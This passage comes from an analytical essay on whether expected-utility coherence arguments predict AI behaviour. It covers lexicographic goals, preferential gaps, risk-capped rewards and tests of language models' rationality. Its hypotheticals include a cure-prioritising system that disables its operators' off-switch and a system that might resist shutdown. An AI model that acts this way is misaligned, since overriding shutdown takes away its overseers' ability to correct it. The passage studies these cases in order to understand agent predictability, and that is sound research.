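Dropping continuity therefore doesn't make the system less worrying, and can make it more single-minded. Suppose it has lexicographic priorities, first to cure a disease and second to obey its operators, who want to switch it off. If it lets them, other researchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding the cure. If it disables the switch, the chance is 90.01 per cent. It disables the switch, because any increase in the chance of a cure takes precedence over obedience. An ordinary maximiser that gives the cure a utility of 1 and obedience a utility of 0.01 would obey, because disabling the switch would add only 0.0001 to its expected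 utility from the cure and lose the 0.01 from obedience.

We may learn too little about a system from only three axioms, but we already learn very little from the original argument unless we know something about the system's goals. Suppose a system pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences seem cyclic, but perhaps it likes to have an apple, then a banana, then a carrot and then an apple again, and is happy to pay for the variety. If we can choose the utilities freely, we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility.

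To predict that a system will seek resources, we have to assume more than that it maximises expected utility, for example that it wants as much as possible of something it can always get more of. If we can justify this assumption about an ordinary maximiser's only utility, we can probably justify it about the top utility of a system that ranks several utilities, and so make the same prediction without continuity. The prediction is less secure if the system can fully achieve its top goal, because its second goal then decides what it does.

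The conclusion of the original argument also survives in a weak form. An AI system will make only finitely many choices, so if it violates only continuity, some expected utility maximiser could have made the same choices. But we can identify that maximiser only after the system has made its choices, so this doesn't help us much in predicting what the system will do.

Some lexicographic systems might change themselves to satisfy continuity. Thinking about lower-priority goals takes computing power that a system could use to serve its top goal slightly better. If ties on the top goal are as rare as Fallenstein believes, the system might rewrite itself to ignore its other goals. It would then maximise the expectation of one utility, as the original argument predicted, but it would have changed to save computing power rather than to avoid exploitation. However, a system that thought about its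 second goal only when it had nothing useful to compute for its top goal would have no such reason to change.

### When the assumption misleads

We could instead keep continuity as an assumption that makes AI systems easier to model. This seems reasonable if we want to know whether a system will gather resources or plan ahead, because the answer rarely depends on its attitude to tiny risks.

Assuming continuity is less reasonable if we want to know whether a system would ever break a particular rule. Suppose we reverse the priorities in the last example, so that the system puts obedience first and the cure second. It won't disable the switch even to raise the chance of a cure from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. An ordinary maximiser that cared a million times as much about obedience as about the cure would still accept a risk of disobeying of just under one in a million to turn certain failure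 into a certain cure. If we assume continuity, we assume that every system would accept some such risk, and whether it would may be what we want to find out.

### Does capability remove exploitable preferences?

The first premise is doubtful too. A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are transitive. This happens if Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Many companies let their boards vote this way despite fierce competition. Presumably few people can money-pump a board, or the benefits of voting outweigh the danger.

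The same may be true of AI systems. A money pump works only if someone knows the system's preferences and controls the things it wants. Most real exploitation relies on lies, threats or better information, and a system that satisfies all the axioms can still fall for a lie. Teaching a system about fraud might protect it more than removing every inconsistency in its preferences. Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation when a system distinguishes many possible outcomes.

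This suggests the weaker premise that competition will push AI systems to avoid the kinds of exploitation they are likely to face. Such pressure may be enough to make their preferences roughly transitive. But it does not push them towards continuity, because an agent that violates only continuity is not exposed to sure losses.

### Completeness

EJT focuses on completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. Then you have what EJT calls a preferential gap, rather than indifference, and your preferences are incomplete.

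An agent with a gap can lose a dollar through two trades, neither of which goes against its preferences. It swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. EJT answers that the agent can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down. The agent has given up the egg, so it won't accept the egg minus a dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees every offer, the policy never requires it to choose something it likes less than another available option.

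Gustafsson's money-pump argument for completeness assumes that what an agent can rationally choose now doesn't depend on what it turned down earlier. Even if this is true of rationality, EJT sees no reason to expect that AI systems will ignore their past choices, since remembering them is useful. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to such systems either.

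Losing completeness changes an agent's behaviour more visibly than losing continuity. Suppose a system chooses the album over the egg. It can then keep the album and receive a dollar, or swap the album for the egg, and it takes the egg. EJT's policy allows this, because the egg isn't worse than anything the system has turned down. But an expected utility maximiser that cared only about what it ended up with would have to satisfy

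u(album) ≥ u(egg) ≥ u(album + $1) > u(album),

which is impossible. Two choices are enough to distinguish this system from every such maximiser, whereas no finite number of choices from finite menus can do this for the survival-first agent.

A system with incomplete preferences is also harder to predict than a lexicographic one. If it has a preferential gap between being switched off today and running for another week, its preferences may not determine whether it resists shutdown or cooperates. A lexicographic system either prefers one option or is indifferent, so if we know its list of utilities, we know what it will do unless the options tie on every utility.

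### Replies to Thornley

Several readers objected to the post's title, saying that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is obviously about coherence and that hardly anyone believes the theorems prove how real AI systems will behave. One of them found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. EJT replied that the post disputes a weaker claim, that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

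Continuity helps EJT's case here, because the survival-first agent has complete preferences and is therefore a counterexample to this claim even if the readers are right about completeness. It is also an example of what one commenter demanded, an agent that is incoherent but doesn't pursue dominated strategies, if "incoherent" means failing to maximise a single expected utility. But the commenter wanted to see what such an agent would do in particular situations, and in any finite number of them an ordinary maximiser could do the same things as the survival-first agent.

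Another reply is that an agent following EJT's policy will come to look as if it had complete preferences. Once it has turned down the album for the egg, it must treat the egg as better than the album minus a dollar, and each further choice adds a restriction. EJT accepts that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but says this could take a very long time or never happen.

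The most effective reply concerns foresight. Suppose a system prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C. It will then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up with A minus two pence when it could have had A for free. If the system knows about the trades in advance, it can avoid the loss by choosing A. But EJT is now less sure that we should assume such knowledge when predicting what AI systems will do. So these systems may face some pressure to have transitive preferences after all.

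This concession doesn't weaken the case against continuity. Armstrong's results show that an agent that violates only continuity avoids a sure loss even if it accepts every trade that looks good at the time.

One commenter proposed a weaker theorem to replace the missing one. We could describe an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of expected utility maximisers, which prefers one option to another only when every member does. EJT thought this sounded right and pointed to a similar published theorem. Another commenter added that we could probably drop continuity too by giving each member a ranked list of utilities instead of one. A prediction based on this model would have to hold for every member's top utility, so it would be weaker than a prediction about a single lexicographic system.

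### Building systems with ordered goals

Whether an AI system satisfies continuity may depend more on how its developers specify its goals than on whether anyone could exploit it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the main methods for training AI systems on human preferences assume that a reward or utility function describes those preferences well. The reward is usually a single number, and a system that maximises the expected total of such rewards satisfies continuity because its developers chose that kind of reward. But developers can choose another kind of reward, and a trained system may end up with goals that differ from its reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agency doesn't require expected utility theory, and that we can design useful systems whose preferences no utility function can represent.

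Shakerinava and colleagues work out what form rewards take without continuity. They consider a system with preferences between lotteries over sequences of events it might experience. They assume completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness. This last condition means that, after any event, the system either ranks the possible continuations as it would have without the event, or is indifferent between them all because the event has already determined how good the sequence is.

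They prove that preferences satisfy these four conditions if and only if there is a lexicographic utility u, a list of d numbers for some finite d, such that

u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ),

where e is the first event and τ is the sequence that follows. The reward r(e) is a list of d numbers. In the ordinary theory with one number, Γ(e) is a discount factor that says how much the future counts after e. Here it is a table of multipliers, arranged so that later rewards of high priority can affect the lower entries of the list but never the reverse. If e settles everything, the multipliers are all zero.

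The formula is simpler if there is only one kind of disaster and the system puts avoiding it first. The first utility u₁ is then minus the chance of disaster, and an ordinary event doesn't change it. The second utility is

u₂(e followed by τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ),

where r(e) and γ(e) are now single numbers. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the chance of avoiding disaster, because a disaster wipes out the rewards that came before it.

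Suppose a delivery robot that does not discount later points earns 10 points now and then chooses a route. The motorway gives 20 points but carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, so it is worth (−0.1, 18). The back roads give 5 points with no risk, so they are worth (0, 5). Including the first 10 points, the motorway is worth (−0.1, 0.9 × 10 + 18) = (−0.1, 27) and the back roads are worth (0, 15), so the robot takes the back roads.

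Continuity matters little for planning. In an ordinary problem of this kind, with finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy that is best from every starting point, depends only on the current state and never requires a random choice. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for lexicographic rewards, provided that the system discounts the future at every level of priority. The delivery robot doesn't meet this condition, because it treats a disaster tomorrow as being as bad as one today. But if it has a fixed number of steps left, it can still find its best plan by working backwards from the last step.

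Developers also often limit risk by having a system maximise reward while keeping the chance of disaster at or below a cap. Shakerinava and colleagues note that this violates independence as well as continuity. Suppose the cap is 1 per cent. A slow route earns nothing and has no risk, while a fast route earns 10 points and has a 2 per cent risk. The system does best by tossing a coin to choose between them, which gives it an expected 5 points at a 1 per cent risk. But an agent that satisfies independence never prefers a mixture of two options to both of them.

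If the system applies the same cap again after the coin selects the fast route, it will find the risk too high and want to switch to the slow one, so before the toss it would pay someone to remove that option. The payment is a sure loss, because the system could have had the same coin toss for free by declining to switch. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason to prefer a strict order of goals to a cap of this kind, even though the strict order violates continuity.

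A strict order has its own problem, because any difference in risk overrides everything else. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that a system's first objective might be to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't affect other computers. Such a system would never answer a question, however useful the answer, if answering raised its chance of getting out from 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. They acknowledge that these objectives suit only cases where we don't want to trade one goal for another, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

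### Testing language models

Researchers have also begun to test whether existing AI systems satisfy the axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, put questions about money and morality to several language models, some of which could write out their reasoning before answering.

| Axiom | What the models had to do |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Give the same answer when the two options swap places |
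| Transitivity | Avoid cycles across three options compared in pairs |
| Independence | Keep a preference when both options are mixed with the same third lottery |
| Continuity | Switch only once between a gamble and a sure sum as the odds improve |

Tak and colleagues found that models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned first. Compliance fell slightly when the researchers instructed models to act as if they felt an emotion, or altered the models' internal activity to produce a similar effect.

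In the example they give for continuity, a model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They tell the model to maximise its monetary gain and raise p from 0 to 100 per cent in five-point steps. A model that follows this instruction switches to the gamble at about 50 per cent, where the gamble's average payoff is also $20. A model that switches once counts as compliant, and switching several times lowers its score.

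But an agent that violates continuity can pass this test. Someone who follows Stochastic Leximin takes the $20 whenever the gamble might pay only $10, that is, at every step from 0 to 95 per cent. They take the gamble at 100 per cent, when it is certain to pay $30, so they switch exactly once and get a perfect score. A model that accepts the gamble at 60 per cent and refuses it at 65 per cent loses points, but its mistake is to prefer a lower chance of the better prize, which violates independence. So the test measures whether a model responds consistently to better odds, and provides almost no evidence about continuity. Because the model is told to maximise money, the test also partly measures whether it follows instructions.

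In another of their experiments, models told to act even mildly afraid never chose to gamble. This looks more like a violation of continuity, but an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of money would also refuse every gamble they were offered. The gambles had a 30 to 70 per cent chance of winning, and their average payoff was never more than about 15 per cent above the sure sum.

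A better test would use outcomes that people might refuse to risk, such as a death, and lower the probability to one in a million, one in a billion and so on. A model that accepted the risk at some probability would satisfy the axiom in that case. If it kept refusing, its choices wouldn't show whether it violated the axiom, but its written reasoning might show whether it had weighed the size of the risk. That evidence would need caution, because a model's reasoning can conflict with its choice. When Tak and colleagues asked a model to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", and then it chose the $30.
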